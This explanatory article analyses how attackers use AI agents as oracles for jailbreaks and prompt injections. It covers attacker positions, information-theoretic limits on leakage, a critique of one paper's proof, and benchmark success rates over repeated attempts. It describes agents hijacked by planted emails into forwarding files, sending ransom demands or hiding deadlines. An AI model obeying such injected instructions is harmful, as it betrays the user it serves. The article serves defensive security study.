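# What an AI agent's visible outcomes reveal to an attacker who queries it repeatedly

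## What does it mean to use an AI agent as an oracle?

An AI agent is an AI model that acts through tools as well as writing text. The model is a large language model, which is trained to continue text, and a program runs it in a loop. The program gives the model a task, carries out the action the model selects (opening a web page, running code, sending a message) and adds the result to the model's next input. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's attack taxonomy, describes agents similarly. Consumers can now buy agents by subscription. OpenAI's Dots browse the web, send email and make purchases through the accounts the user connects (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*). OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* gives the example of an agent that detects a price cut on a television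 the user has already bought, checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user approves.

An attacker can target such a system with a jailbreak or a prompt injection. In a jailbreak, a user gets a model to produce what its developer meant it to refuse. In a prompt injection, somebody hides instructions in content that the agent reads, such as an email, so that the agent acts for that person instead of its user. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes the two by whose wishes the attacker defeats, the model designer's in a jailbreak and the user's in a prompt injection. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, a Google DeepMind report (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025), instead counts a jailbreak as a "direct" prompt injection and uses "indirect" only for hidden instructions.

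Prompt injection is possible because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. Nothing reliably distinguishes the user's request from a sentence in an email that reads like one. *Attackers Hide AI Prompt Injections Inside Phishing Emails* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that the security company Barracuda found phishing emails written to manipulate AI assistants as well as human readers.

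An attacker of either kind rarely knows beforehand which wording will work, so they try several and use the agent as an oracle. In computer security, an oracle is any system whose answers to an attacker's chosen inputs depend on something the attacker does not know. The answers can reveal very little. Some of the best-known oracles in cryptography were servers that revealed only whether a message had valid padding, the filler that brings it to a standard length. The answers do not have to be accurate either, since a small statistical correlation with the truth is often enough for an attacker with time and a computer.

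An agent fits this definition. The unknown thing may be a stored secret, such as the developer's hidden instructions (the system prompt) or the contents of a private mailbox. It may also be a fact about the agent's behaviour, such as which wording would get it to forward the mailbox. *Bits Leaked per Query* (Kaneko and Baldwin, 2025) covers both with one notion, a "target property" that the attacker cannot know until the reply arrives. The behavioural case is awkward for defenders because an attacker who finds a working prompt by trying it on the live target has already carried out the attack.

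Here, a query is one input together with whatever the attacker can observe afterwards. An adaptive attacker chooses each query based on earlier outcomes, while a non-adaptive attacker works through a list prepared in advance. Kaneko and Baldwin ran both kinds of attack against seven language models, with a cap of 2,000 queries per attack. The adaptive attacks needed fewer queries when the replies included the model's internal scores for each word. The non-adaptive attacks needed exactly the same number with or without the scores, because they didn't use them.

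"Adaptive" has a second meaning in this literature. Nasr and colleagues call an attacker adaptive if they redesign the attack to counter a particular defence. An attacker could do that from the defence's published description, without sending any queries. In practice the meanings overlap, since the automated attacks in their study also revise their prompts in response to results.

### Where the attacker stands

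How much an attacker can learn depends first of all on where the replies go.

A user can send an agent one message after another and read every reply. Vassilev and colleagues call this capability query access, and anyone attempting a jailbreak has it. With many agents, the user can also read a log of the tools the agent called.

An outsider who plants content has a different capability, which the same taxonomy calls resource control. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) points out that this attacker needs no access to the conversation between user and agent, only the ability to put text somewhere the agent will look, such as a web page, an email or a database record. But the agent's reply goes to the user, so the outsider sees only effects that leave the system, such as an email arriving in the outsider's inbox or a request, perhaps containing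 the user's private data, to a web address the outsider controls.

Some successful attacks produce no such effect. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes a scenario in which a planted email gets an agent to mark a message about a critical contract deadline as read, so that the user misses the deadline. An outsider would see the same thing whether this attack succeeded or failed, at least until the consequences became public.

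In the last position, the attacker practises on a copy of the same agent under their own account. They have a user's full view of the copy and turn to the victim only when the prompt is ready. Shi and colleagues test Google's Gemini models against such an attacker, who does not know the victim's private data and so tunes the injection on made-up data and conversations, hoping that it carries over. *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models* (2026) describes a different attack that also has a practice stage, in which the attacker infers secrets from an assistant's harmless-looking replies. The attacker studies the shared public model before choosing a victim, then sends a small number of ordinary messages to the assistant that holds the secret. Only the company that runs the model could observe the practice stage, so the victim has no log of it.

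In one careful test, attacks practiced on some tasks also worked on others. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), describes how its staff and British colleagues developed injections on a random subset of tasks in a simulated office, then tried them on office tasks they had held back. The strongest new attack succeeded 81% of the time, compared with 11% for the strongest existing one. The new attacks also worked in simulated banking, travel and messaging environments for which nobody had tuned them. The percentages are dated because the target was an October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but the transfer between settings matters more to an attacker who rehearses.

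How useful a rehearsal is also depends on how closely the attacker's copy matches the target agent. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) distinguishes an attacker who knows the exact task and environment, including file names and recipient addresses, from one who has no idea what the user will ask for. Real rehearsals fall somewhere between the two. OpenAI advertises Dots as assistants that learn what matters to each user. An agent with months of a user's habits in its memory presumably differs more from the fresh copy in an attacker's account than a plain chatbot would, but it is unclear how much protection that gives.

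These positions matter when reading published success rates. The 464 contestants in the competition that Dziemian and colleagues ran played the role of outsiders but saw far more than an outsider would. They could read the conversation leading up to the injection, knew the exact tool call they had to provoke, and watched the agent's response before deciding whether to submit an attempt for judging. They made about four attempts for every one they submitted. Dziemian and colleagues acknowledge that this is more permissive than real conditions and treat their results as an upper bound for attacks confined to a single turn. The success rates are reasonable for an attacker who can rehearse, but too high for a stranger who sends emails without seeing how the agent responds.

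### What comes back

A query's observable outcome is everything about its result that reaches the attacker. It can range from a complete transcript to nothing, and the same event can look quite different to a user and to an outsider. An attacker who rehearses on a copy of the agent sees what a user of that copy would see.

| Outcome | To a user | To an outsider who planted content |
|---|---|---|
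| Full text of the reply | Visible | Visible only if the agent writes to the outsider |
| Token probabilities | Visible where the provider's interface returns them | Hidden |
| Visible reasoning | Seldom available in raw form | Hidden |
| Bare refusal | Visible | Looks like silence |
| Tool action | Often visible in a log | Visible if it touches an inbox, website or account the outsider controls |
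| Delay | Measurable | Blurred by the wait until the agent opens the content |
| Error | Visible if the interface reports it | Usually looks like silence |
| Nothing at all | Rare | The normal result of a failed attempt |

A language model produces text by assigning a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). An interface that returns those probabilities gives the attacker a graded signal. If the model refuses two prompts but was nearly certain to refuse one and close to complying with the other, the attacker knows which to keep working on. Visible reasoning, the text in which a model works through a problem before answering, can give the attacker similar information in plain English. Dziemian and colleagues note that providers of the leading models typically withhold the raw reasoning.

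Delay is an example of a side channel, which leaks information through how a system runs, such as its timing or memory use, rather than through its official output. An unusually fast refusal might mean that a separate filter blocked the prompt before it reached the model, which the refusal's wording doesn't reveal.

Silence is the hardest outcome to interpret. An outsider whose email produces no visible effect cannot tell whether the agent never opened it, read it and ignored the instructions, tried to comply but was blocked by another safeguard, or asked the user for approval and was refused. Each explanation would call for a different next attempt.

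### Bits, entropy and mutual information

To compare such different outcomes one needs a common unit. Shannon (1948), in *A Mathematical Theory of Communication*, supplied it, crediting the name "bit" to the statistician John Tukey. One bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. More generally, learning that something of probability p has happened gives

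information = log₂(1/p) bits.

A fair coin landing heads gives log₂(2) = 1 bit. A coin with two heads gives none, because everybody knew the result already.

Entropy measures how uncertain someone is before finding out. It is the average information they would gain from learning the truth X, with each possible value x weighted by its probability:

H(X) = Σ p(x) · log₂(1/p(x)).

For 1,024 equally likely possibilities, the entropy is log₂(1,024) = 10 bits.

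Mutual information is the part of that uncertainty which an observation Z removes on average:

I(X;Z) = H(X) − H(X|Z),

where H(X|Z) is the entropy that remains once the attacker has seen Z. This is the exact meaning of leakage. *Multi-Stage Prompt Inference Attacks on Enterprise LLM Systems* (2025) applies the formula to an entire exchange, taking X as a company secret and Z as the full series of queries and replies, and counts an attack as successful when the remaining entropy is close to zero. Kaneko and Baldwin apply it to one reply at a time and speak of bits leaked per query.

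Leakage is only the information a reply gives about what the attacker wants to know, so a thousand words on the weather may leak nothing. The length of a reply matters little, since even one word may leak a great deal.

It also depends less on the number of possible replies than one might expect, as a guessing game shows. Somebody picks a whole number from 1 to 1,024, all equally likely, and a player has to find it. In one version, the player asks whether the number is higher than 512, then whether it is higher than the midpoint of the remaining half, and so on. Each answer halves the possibilities, so it carries exactly one bit. After 10 answers, the player has all 10 bits and knows the number.

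In the other version, the player names a number and hears only "right" or "wrong". The first guess is right with probability 1/1,024. If it is wrong, 1,023 possibilities remain, and the player has gained log₂(1,024/1,023), or about 0.0014 bits. A correct guess would give all 10 bits, but it is so unlikely that the first guess gives only about 0.011 bits on average. The player can do no better than try the numbers one by one, which takes about 512 guesses on average. It takes 512 wrong guesses to gain one bit, which the player of the higher-or-lower game gains from one question. *Using Information Entropy To Make Choices / Choose Experiments* (2025) makes the same point with a one-player version of Battleship, where each miss rules out a single square.

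Both versions allow two possible answers. The fifty-fold difference in effort comes from whether a failure shows the player where to aim next.

A bare refusal such as "I can't help with that" resembles the answer "wrong" in the game. But prompts are related to one another in a way that the game's numbers are not. If one wording works, similar wordings probably work too, so one refusal may count against a whole family of similar prompts. An agent may also respond differently to the same task on two occasions, as CAISI observes. A single refusal is therefore weaker evidence that a prompt is bad than a single "wrong" is about a number. An attacker who learns nothing may still get through by sending the same prompt again, so a high success rate after many attempts doesn't prove that the attacker learned anything from the failures.

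The question is how much an agent's failures reveal to an attacker who keeps trying, and which defences reduce that. A rate limit caps the number of queries but doesn't reduce what each one leaks. Output coarsening reduces the number of outcomes an attacker can tell apart, though the guessing game shows that two can be enough. Stateful monitoring judges each query together with earlier ones, to try to recognise the search before it succeeds. How much any of these defences can help depends partly on the mathematical limits on what a series of answers can reveal, and partly on which of the attacker's queries the defender sees.

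## How much can a series of answers reveal at most?

Suppose an attacker sees q answers from an agent and then makes one attempt that counts. Their advantage over someone who makes the attempt blind has a limit that depends on how many different answers they could have seen.

The starting point is the blind success probability, p0, which is the chance that the attacker's best single attempt works if they have seen no outcomes. It accounts for everything the attacker does not know, including which weaknesses this agent has and any randomness in how it behaves. In the guessing game with 1,024 numbers, p0 is 1/1,024.

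### Counting the histories

Suppose each answer takes one of m values. The attacker can write the whole attack beforehand as a branching plan, with a first query, a second query for each possible answer to the first, and so on. After q answers there are at most m^q different sequences of answers, and the plan includes one final attempt for each.

No attempt in the plan can work with probability above p0, or the blind attacker would have chosen it. The chance that the attack follows a particular history and then succeeds is therefore also at most p0. Adding up the histories gives the counting bound:

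success ≤ m^q · p0.

Rolling dice to choose queries doesn't help, because a random plan is only an average over fixed ones.

The same limit follows from imagining an attacker with no access to the agent, who guesses q answers at random and follows the plan as if they were real. The guesses are all correct with probability 1/m^q, so this attacker succeeds at least 1/m^q times as often as the real one. An attacker without access succeeds with probability at most p0, so the real one succeeds with probability at most p0 · m^q. *Leakage-Resilient Cryptography from Minimal Assumptions* uses this intuition to explain that many cryptographic schemes survive the leak of a few bits because an attacker had a reasonable chance of guessing those bits anyway.

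The higher-or-lower game reaches the limit exactly. Ten yes-or-no answers multiply the initial 1/1,024 chance of success by 2^10, which makes success certain. Making p0 small gives a defender little protection against such an attacker, who needs only one more question each time p0 is halved.

### When every failure looks the same

Now let every query be an attempt in its own right, and let all failures look alike. An outsider who plants emails and sees nothing unless one of them works is roughly in this position. Their plan has no branches. Before the third attempt, the only possible history is two failures, so they could have chosen the third prompt before sending the first. Adapting is useless, and the attack amounts to a list of q prompts, each of which works with probability at most p0. This gives the blind-search bound:

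success ≤ q · p0.

The right-or-wrong game reaches this limit, since five guesses win with probability 5/1,024. Most real searches stay below it because different attempts would often succeed in the same cases. If each attempt works independently 1% of the time, at least one of 100 attempts succeeds with probability 63%. If the 100 prompts are close paraphrases that all work or fail together, that probability is only 1%, the same as for a single attempt.

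Combining the two arguments gives a limit on the attacker's chance of success. If an attempt can fail in f ways that the attacker can tell apart, the plan contains one first prompt, f second prompts, f² third prompts and so on, so the chance of success within q attempts is at most p0 · (1 + f + f² + … + f^(q−1)). The table gives the smallest number of attempts at which this limit reaches 50%.

| Kinds of failure the attacker can tell apart | p0 = 1 in 1,000 | p0 = 1 in 1,000,000 |
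|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 9 | 19 |
| 3 | 7 | 13 |
| 10 | 4 | 7 |

Nearly all the protection comes from making all failures look identical. If a defender only reduces ten kinds of failure to two, the attacker needs just five to twelve more attempts in the worst case.

The worst case requires each failure to narrow down the remaining prompts as neatly as "higher" or "lower" narrows down the numbers in a guessing game, and an agent's refusals are unlikely to do that. If the agent picks between two refusal wordings at random, the attacker can tell them apart but learns nothing from the difference. Real agents fall between the two bounds. A reply of only 20 tokens, drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000, could take 10^100 different values, which makes the counting bound useless after a single reply, yet hardly any of those differences bear on which prompt would work next. Counting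 wordings can also miss information, because two refusals with the same wording may arrive after different delays.

Both bounds assume that earlier attempts don't affect how the agent responds to later ones. If earlier messages in a conversation make the agent more compliant, the whole conversation counts as one attempt, and p0 has to be the chance that the best conversation works.

They also depend on what the attacker knew at the start. Espiritu, Kamara and Moataz make this point in *Bayesian Leakage Analysis* about attacks on encrypted databases, where researchers usually report the share of secrets an attack recovers. They imagine a database that leaks nothing and an attacker whose background data is identical to its contents. An "attack" that just returns the background data recovers 100% of the secrets. They argue that researchers should compare an attack with the best guess from the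 same background knowledge. For an attacker who has rehearsed on a copy of the agent, p0 should therefore include what the rehearsal revealed. It may already be close to 1, in which case the victim's agent can reveal little more.

### How much adapting can gain

An adaptive attacker, who chooses each query after seeing the earlier answers, can need far fewer queries than one who follows a fixed list. For example, a system keeps a random 16-bit code in one of 16 drawers. One query reveals which drawer holds the code. Each of 16 other queries opens one drawer and returns the code if it is there, or a fresh random string if it isn't. An adaptive attacker gets the code in two queries by asking for the drawer's number and then opening that drawer. An attacker with a fixed list needs 17 queries to be sure of getting the code, because the list must include the query for the number and all 16 drawers.

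Boreale and Pampaloni, in *Quantitative Information Flow under Generic Leakage Functions and Adaptive Adversaries*, prove a general limit on this advantage for systems that keep no memory between queries. For any adaptive plan, some fixed list of queries reveals at least as much and is at most *n* times as long, where *n* is the number of available queries. This is because a list that repeats every available query often enough contains every branch the adaptive attacker might have taken. They also show that if neither kind of attacker has a query limit, both eventually learn everything except distinctions that no query exposes.

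The result is useful for a database that permits a dozen queries, because a tester can get by with fixed lists. But an agent accepts any text, so there are so many possible queries that the factor puts no practical limit on what an attacker can gain by adapting.

### The same bound for classifiers

Głuch and Urbanke (2020), in *Query Complexity of Adversarial Attacks*, prove the counting bound for a different target, a classifier that sorts inputs such as images into two classes. An attacker changes an input slightly, often too little for a human to notice, so that the classifier mislabels it. With a full description of the classifier, an attacker could find every input for which such a change exists. Głuch and Urbanke ask how many queries an attacker without that description needs to do half as well.

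The attacker sends points of their choice to the classifier and sees only which of two labels it returns. Each query may depend on earlier answers. After at most q queries, the attacker must commit to a rule that specifies a small change for every input. The query complexity is the smallest q for which some attacker's rule has at least a 99% chance of causing at least half the errors that full knowledge would allow. The attacker has unlimited computing power and knows the true labels, the data distribution and the learning algorithm. The only things they don't know are which examples the classifier was trained on and any random choices made in training.

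Let κ be the chance of failure that the attacker will accept, and let p0 be the chance that the best single rule, chosen blind, meets the target. The theorem is

q ≥ log₂((1 − κ) / p0).

Rearranged, this is 1 − κ ≤ 2^q · p0, the counting bound with two possible answers.

The proof represents the attacker's plan as a tree, with a query at every fork and a finished rule at every leaf. Each possible training set leads the attacker to one leaf. The rule at a given leaf works for training sets whose total probability is at most p0, so the tree needs at least (1 − κ)/p0 leaves for the attacker to succeed with probability 1 − κ. A tree with q yes-or-no forks along each path has at most 2^q leaves. Głuch and Urbanke use entropy for this last step instead of counting leaves, and get the same result. If the best blind rule has a one-in-a-million chance of working, an attacker who wants to succeed 99%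 of the time needs at least 20 queries.

Twenty queries is little protection, and a stronger guarantee requires a far smaller p0. Głuch and Urbanke prove such a guarantee for the nearest-neighbour classifier, which gives each input the label of the closest training example. When the two classes lie on parallel line segments, they show that the number of queries an attacker needs grows at least in proportion to the number of training examples. The classifier's mistakes in one place depend only on nearby examples, so finding a weak spot at one end of the segments reveals almost nothing about the other end, and the attacker has to search everywhere.

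A classifier that separates the same two classes with a straight line is much easier to attack. The attacker finds two points on the line by repeatedly halving the interval that contains each one, and then knows the whole boundary. The number of queries needed doesn't depend on the number of training examples.

Something similar should hold for agents. An attacker learns little from a failed prompt about whether the next will work if the agent's weaknesses are scattered and unrelated, but if many of them share a cause, a few well-chosen queries may expose it. The nearest-neighbour guarantee is weaker here than it sounds, because it concerns an attacker who has to find weak spots across the whole range of inputs, while somebody attacking an agent usually needs only one prompt that works.

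### Measuring leakage by the chance of a correct guess

Researchers who study leaks from computer programs reached the counting bound from another direction. In 2009 the computer scientist Geoffrey Smith defined the vulnerability of a secret as the highest probability of any of its values, which is the chance of guessing it correctly in one try. This is p0 for an attacker who wants to name the secret. The min-entropy is the same quantity on a logarithmic scale:

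H∞(X) = log₂(1/p0).

Shannon's entropy can be very misleading about that chance. Suppose a user picks the password "password" half the time and a random 128-bit string otherwise. The Shannon entropy is 65 bits, which sounds safe, but an attacker who tries "password" first is right half the time, so the min-entropy is only one bit.

Min-entropy leakage is the drop in min-entropy once the attacker has seen the answers. It equals log₂(success after / p0), so each leaked bit doubles the chance of a correct guess. By the counting bound, q answers with m possible values each leak at most q · log₂ m bits. Smith (2011) surveys the theory built on this measure and compares the measure with mutual information.

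Mutual information and min-entropy leakage can differ enormously for the same system. Suppose two systems each hold a random 1,000-bit secret. The first always reveals the first bit and nothing else. The second reveals the entire secret one time in 1,000 and otherwise reveals nothing. Both leak exactly one bit of mutual information, so a defender who measured only the average number of bits leaked would rate them as equally safe. But an attacker's chance of guessing the secret is 2^−999 against the first system and about one in 1,000 against the second, whose min-entropy leakage is about 990 bits.

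Mutual information is still better for estimating how long an attacker needs to accumulate evidence from many answers that each reveal little.

### Rare and noisy answers

An answer with two possible values can carry one bit, but it usually carries less. If one value has probability p, the entropy of the answer is

h(p) = p · log₂(1/p) + (1 − p) · log₂(1/(1 − p)),

which reaches one bit only at p = 50%. An attempt that works 1% of the time has an outcome worth about 0.08 bits on average because, as in the right-or-wrong game, the informative result is so rare.

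Noise can reduce the information in each answer even further. Suppose the true answer to a question is yes or no with equal probability, and a random error flips the agent's answer 40% of the time. Each answer then leaks 1 − h(0.4), or about 0.03 bits, so an attacker needs about 34 of them to collect as much information as one reliable answer provides.

That figure is an average over long, well-designed series of questions. An attacker who repeats a single yes-or-no question and takes the majority answer needs about 65 answers to be right 95% of the time, and about 130 to be right 99% of the time. These figures assume that the noise in each answer is independent. If the agent makes the same mistake every time it gets the same question, repeating the question reveals nothing more. Differential privacy adds calibrated noise to answers about a database and formally guarantees that they leak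 information slowly.

### Do leakier agents fall faster?

If an attack needs a fixed amount of evidence and gains I bits per query, the number of queries N should be proportional to 1/I. Kaneko and Baldwin tested this on GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-R1, three OLMo 2 models and two Llama 4 models.

Kaneko and Baldwin set the attacker three tasks: extract the system prompt, get a harmful reply, and recover the text of a Wikibooks article that they had made the model unlearn. An extraction counted as a success when the recovered text was at least 80% similar to the original on a standard measure of overlap. A harmful reply counted as a success when OpenAI's moderation classifier flagged it.

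The attacker saw the reply alone, the reply with token probabilities, the reply with the model's reasoning, or all three. Kaneko and Baldwin trained a small neural network on pairs of observations and success labels to estimate the leakage, I, for each level of disclosure. They plotted the number of queries, N, against I on logarithmic scales, where a slope of −1 means doubling the leakage halves the number of queries.

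For adaptive attacks, the average slopes across the seven models ran from −0.97 to −1.03, all close to −1. For non-adaptive attacks, which don't use the extra information, they ran from −0.32 to 0.26. Kaneko and Baldwin report that no adaptive slope differs significantly from −1, although their table lists a p-value of 0.039 for DeepSeek-R1. One such result is unsurprising among so many tests. Making the models' output less random reduced the leakage and raised the number of queries the attacks needed, again with slopes near −1.

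The attacker needed far fewer queries when it could see more. Kaneko and Baldwin give round figures of a thousand queries with the reply alone, a hundred with token probabilities added, and a few dozen with the full reasoning. If the inverse law holds, probabilities raised the leakage about tenfold over the reply alone, and reasoning raised it about thirtyfold. The models are old, so the counts may not carry over to current agents. The slopes are more interesting, and they come with a mathematical argument meant to apply to any model.

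### Where the proof goes wrong

The argument has serious errors, which are still there in the final version published by NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. Its main theorem states that an attacker who wants a probability of error no higher than ε needs at least

log₂(1/ε) / I

queries, however cleverly they adapt. Here I is the most that any one query can leak.

A fair coin toss is a counterexample to this. If the hidden property is the result of the toss and the agent reports it truthfully, one query leaks one bit and leaves no chance of error. Yet by the formula, an attacker would need ten queries to reduce the chance of error to one in 1,000.

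The proof starts soundly, from a standard result called Fano's inequality, which links the attacker's probability of error to their remaining uncertainty. It notes that this uncertainty must be below log₂(1/ε), and then concludes that the attacker must have learned at least log₂(1/ε) bits. That doesn't follow. For a fair coin, the correct conclusion is

N · I ≥ 1 − h(ε).

The right-hand side never exceeds one bit, however small ε becomes, because there is only one bit to learn.

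The drawer example shows another gap in the proof, which measures I for an attacker who has seen nothing yet. For that attacker, opening a drawer leaks one bit on average (16 bits, one time in 16), and asking for the drawer's number leaks four. The proof therefore implies that two queries can leak at most eight bits. But an attacker who asks for the number and then opens that drawer learns all 20 bits, four for the drawer and 16 for the code. Repairing this step would require defining I as the most that a query can leak at any stage of an attack, including after the attacker has learned where to look.

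Kaneko and Baldwin do better with long secrets such as system prompts. If the secret is equally likely to be any of K strings, and the answers are independent of one another once the secret is fixed, they show that the attacker needs at least

((1 − ε) · log₂ K − 1) / I

queries. This is sound. For a 100-bit secret, an error of 1% and the noisy answers described above, it comes to about 3,400 queries. What drives the cost here is the length of the secret, and demanding greater accuracy adds very little.

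They also try to prove that a good attacker can match the bound log₂(1/ε)/I. Their method is a sequential test, in which the attacker keeps a running total of the evidence for and against a yes-or-no property and stops once it is strong enough. Let P be the distribution of answers if the property holds and Q the distribution if it doesn't. The relative entropy D(P‖Q) is the average evidence, in bits, that one answer gives for P over Q when P is true. Kaneko and Baldwin equate the mutual information with the average of D(P‖Q) and D(Q‖P). When the two cases are equally likely, it is really the Jensen–Shannon divergence,

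I = ½ D(P‖M) + ½ D(Q‖M),

where M is an equal mixture of P and Q. This can never exceed one bit, while the average of the two relative entropies has no upper limit. For answers with a 40% error rate, the correct value is 0.029 bits, and the average of the relative entropies is 0.117.

The inverse law still holds despite this mistake when leakage is weak. If P and Q are nearly the same, D is about four times I, whatever form the answers take. A sequential test needs roughly log₂(1/ε)/D answers, or log₂(1/ε)/(4I), so halving the leakage still doubles the number of answers needed. If each answer has a 40% chance of being wrong, an attacker can stop as soon as yes or no is ahead by 12 answers and reach the wrong conclusion less than 1% of the time. This takes 59 answers on average, compared with the theorem's supposed minimum of 229 for the same task.

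So an attacker can beat the published floor by a factor of four in just the conditions where the inverse law works best. None of Kaneko and Baldwin's adaptive attacks fell below the floor. They treat this as confirmation of the theorem, but it is better read as an observation about those attacks, because a more efficient attack could fall below the floor without violating information theory.

### Finding a working prompt is a different problem

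The bigger difficulty is that a sequential test does not describe a jailbreak. Every answer in a sequential test bears on one fixed question, whereas each success flag in a jailbreak applies only to the prompt the attacker has just sent. An attacker can therefore be certain that one prompt fails without being any closer to finding one that works.

The formula log₂(1/ε)/I can also give far fewer queries than an attacker needs. Suppose that each attempt independently has a 1% chance of working and that failures reveal nothing about other prompts. The attacker then needs 459 attempts for a 99% chance of at least one success. Each outcome carries 0.08 bits about whether that attempt worked, so the formula gives only 82 queries. The attacker does receive those bits, but they concern only prompts already tried and don't help in choosing the next one.

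This also makes it hard to say what Kaneko and Baldwin measured. In their jailbreak task, the moderation classifier determines success from the text of the reply, so an attacker who can read the reply has everything needed to work out the flag, and token probabilities can't add information about it. Yet they report that showing probabilities or reasoning raised the leakage by about half a bit per query. Part of that increase may come from how they estimated I. The probabilities probably helped the attacker, as the lower query counts suggest, by indicating which similar prompts would come closer to working. Kaneko and Baldwin's definition of leakage doesn't isolate this information, which is about the agent's behaviour in general.

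The theory fits system prompt extraction better, because the secret stays the same and each reply can reveal more of it. Even there, the attacker may first have to find a kind of request that the agent will answer.

The blind-search bound gives a more direct test of whether an attacker learned anything from failures. Suppose the best single prompt works in 2% of cases, and an adaptive attack succeeds in 50% of cases within ten attempts. If failures were uninformative, ten attempts could succeed in at most 20% of cases, so the failures must have helped. The test needs an accurate value of p0, the success rate of the best available opening prompt. An attack's own first attempt may have a much lower success rate. If an attack works through a fixed list with its weakest prompts first, its success rate can climb far above ten times that of its first attempt, even though it learns nothing from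 failures.

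## How much do repeated attempts help against current agents?

Tests of AI agents increasingly report how often an attacker succeeds within a given number of attempts. More attempts can help in three ways. An attacker can repeat the same attack until it happens to work, because agents behave partly at random. They can try a list of different attacks prepared in advance. Or they can adapt, using the result of each attempt to write the next one. Only adaptation uses the agent as an oracle, because the other two methods work just as well for an attacker who sees nothing until an attack succeeds.

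### Repeating one attack

CAISI measured the effect of repetition separately, on the same October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet that it used to test transfer between tasks. It chose five malicious tasks, ranging from sending a harmless email to a stranger to emailing out the user's five largest files, deleting the originals and sending the user a ransom demand. A single attempt succeeded 57% of the time on average. With 25 attempts per attack, the average success rate rose to 80%.

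Nobody improved the attacks between attempts, so the whole gain came from the agent's randomness. The gain was still much smaller than independent attempts would give. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, all 25 would fail less than once in a billion times, but all 25 failed in a fifth of the cases.

The likely explanation is that the cases differ. Suppose an attack can never work in 20% of cases and works 71% of the time in the rest. The first attempt then succeeds in 57% of cases. By the third attempt the total reaches 78%, and further attempts can't raise it past 80%. The real cases surely vary more than this, since CAISI found large differences in success between the five tasks. But repetition seems to make an unreliable attack reliable where the attack can work at all, and to do little elsewhere.

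### Trying many prepared attacks

Gray Swan, the security company that hosted the competition described by Dziemian and colleagues, also makes benchmarks from attacks people wrote in such contests. It runs the attacks against newer models and reports the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. These benchmarks test how much it helps to try a variety of attacks. The attacks are written before the test begins, so no attempt depends on how an earlier one turned out.

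The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports how often attacks succeeded against the model, which Anthropic released in late 2025. Attackers succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%.

If every attempt on Opus 4.5 had an independent 4.7% chance of working, ten attempts would succeed

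1 − 0.953^10 = 38%

of the time, and 100 attempts 99% of the time. The observed figures are lower, which again suggests that some scenarios are much harder than others. A very simple model comes close to all three. Suppose that 37% of the scenarios are immune, and that each attempt in the others has a 7.5% chance. One attempt then succeeds 4.7% of the time, ten attempts 34% and 100 attempts 63%.

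Three numbers are too few to establish this model, and other mixtures would fit about as well. But the model does show that the average success rate may be a poor guide to any particular agent. The average is 4.7%, yet no scenario in the model has that rate. In most scenarios an attacker with 100 attempts is almost certain to succeed, and in the rest the attacker would never succeed, however many attempts they made.

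Later Claude models did so well on that benchmark that it was no longer useful for comparing them, and Anthropic stopped reporting it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, a report of test results published with the model in July, uses a newer benchmark with 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. The selection favoured attacks that had worked on several models. The scenarios cover coding, software tool use, and computer use, in which the agent operates a screen as a person would. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, from September, uses an enlarged version with 37 scenarios and 1,804 attacks.

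| Test | Model | 1 attempt | 15 attempts | 15 independent attempts would give |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% | 7% |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% | 3% |
| July 2026 | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% | 38% |
| September 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 4.8% | 6% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 0.6% | 6.5% | 9% |
| September 2026 | Claude Fable 5.1 | 0.1% | 1.0% | 1% |

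The late-2025 figures come from a different benchmark, so the fall from 4.7% for Opus 4.5 to 0.2% for Opus 5 doesn't measure progress. The July and September tests aren't comparable either. Opus 5's rate roughly doubled between them, but the September test had new scenarios and attacks, and it was run with a safety filter left on that passes some requests to an older model.

Comparisons within one test are safer than comparisons across tests. In July, a single attempt on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded more often than 15 attempts on Opus 5. In September, attacks succeeded within 15 attempts 9.2% of the time against Gemini 3.7 Flash, the most resistant model from another developer, and between 24% and 53% of the time against most of the others. Gray Swan tested those models through their public services, which may include extra safeguards. Anthropic also left out models that contestants had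 attacked directly, because some of the attacks had been tailored to them.

When a single attempt rarely succeeds, the chance of success grows almost in proportion to the number of attempts. Attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded in five of 7,124 runs, or 0.07%, and the success rates with 10 and 15 attempts were about 10 and 15 times as high. For GPT-5.6 Sol, 15 attempts succeeded only about six times as often as one, probably because attackers succeeded early in the easy scenarios and used their remaining attempts on hard ones.

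The averages also combine very different kinds of agent. Within 15 attempts, attacks on Fable 5.1 succeeded 4.1% of the time in computer use, 0.3% in coding and never in tool use. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) announced the next version in November, so even these figures are not for the newest version.

### Six thousand emails to one assistant

A public challenge in February 2026 tested a variety of attacks on a single agent. Fernando Irarrázaval set up a personal assistant on OpenClaw, a program for running AI agents, and invited anyone to email it. The assistant used Claude Opus 4.6 and had access to a file of secrets, which about 15 lines of instructions told it not to reveal. The prize for extracting the file rose to $1,000. Willison (2026) reports in *What happened after 2,000 people tried to hack my AI assistant* that none of the 6,000 attempts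 made by June had succeeded.

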